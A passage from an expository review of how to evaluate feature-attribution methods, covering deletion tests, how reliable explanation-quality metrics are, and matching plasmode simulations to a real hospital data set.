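Niwarthana and colleagues checked for this second problem by running the deletion test in two ways. One resets each variant separately, which can produce genomes that nobody has and favours methods that treat variants independently. The other replaces the altered genome with the nearest one in the data, which favours their own method. Both ranked the methods in nearly the same order, so the result probably did not depend on the choice of replacement.

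Selbæk and Hammer tested the quality metrics themselves. They deliberately damaged explanations, either by adding noise to the effect curves or by shuffling the effects among an input's values. They then recorded how often each metric rated the intact version better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Metric | Prefers the intact explanation, average | Shuffled effects only |
|---|---|---|
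| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of inputs with their averages and checks whether the prediction changes as the scores imply. Infidelity does a similar check with small random changes to the inputs. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and both usually scored the damaged version as better.

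Recognising a badly damaged explanation is easier than choosing between two reasonable methods. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked four methods on the same model and data, their own metric had a correlation of only 0.45 with the faithfulness correlation metric. On some real data, the methods may perform about equally well. In *AGOP-IxG*, methods that differed clearly on planted data had almost equal deletion results on adult incomes.

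A deletion test is therefore most likely to agree with the known answer when the differences in quality are large, the altered inputs still look like the training data, and the remaining inputs cannot replace the deleted ones.

### Matching a simulation to an application

An analyst who wants to know whether an attribution method will work on a particular data set can build a simulation that resembles that data. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (Sauer, 2025) discusses how to derive the parts of a simulation from real data and how to choose the data sets systematically, so that researchers are less likely to overgeneralise.

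One option is a plasmode simulation, which keeps real rows of inputs and generates only the outcome. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (2023) explains that resampling whole rows reproduces much of the dependence between inputs without a formula for it. But resampling can strengthen or distort correlations. The analyst must still choose the function that generates the outcome, and *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) notes a lack of research on how this often arbitrary choice affects the results.

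Suppose a hospital has 300 patients with 40 measurements each, and a boosted-tree model trained on 240 of them explains 30% of the variance in recovery time for the other 60. The analyst could match the simulation to these data as follows.

**Sample size.** Each replicate should train on 240 rows, because training on 2,000 would give overly optimistic results. If the analyst resamples patients with replacement, she should separate training and test patients first, or copies of the same patient will appear in both sets. All replicates draw on the same 300 patients, so the spread of their results will understate the uncertainty about new patients.

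Using whole rows preserves the correlations among each patient's measurements. The analyst should draw the drivers at random from all 40 columns in each replicate, so that some drivers have close copies among the other columns and some don't. She can then report capture separately for the two groups of drivers. Many of the other columns will be proxies for drivers, so the answer key needs a rule for scoring them.

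**Signal strength.** With a signal-to-noise ratio of s, the best possible model explains s/(1 + s) of the variance, so explaining 30% requires a ratio of at least 0.43. A model trained on 240 rows will explain less than the best possible one, so the analyst should raise the ratio until the same model, tuned the same way, explains about 30% of the variance in the simulated outcome.

Nobody knows how many of the 40 measurements matter, so the analyst should run the simulation with several numbers of drivers, such as 3, 10 and 20, and recalculate the chance levels each time.

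The form of the function can matter as much as the number of rows. In the genotype study, Integrated Gradients did better with 500 people and additive effects (0.44) than with 2,000 people and interacting effects (0.31). Simulated data that match the 30% can still have the wrong form, because a simple function with a lot of noise and a complicated function with little noise can be equally hard to predict. The analyst should simulate both. If the method finds the drivers of the simple function but misses those of the complicated one, she can't yet trust its ranking of the real measurements, because either kind of function could have produced them.
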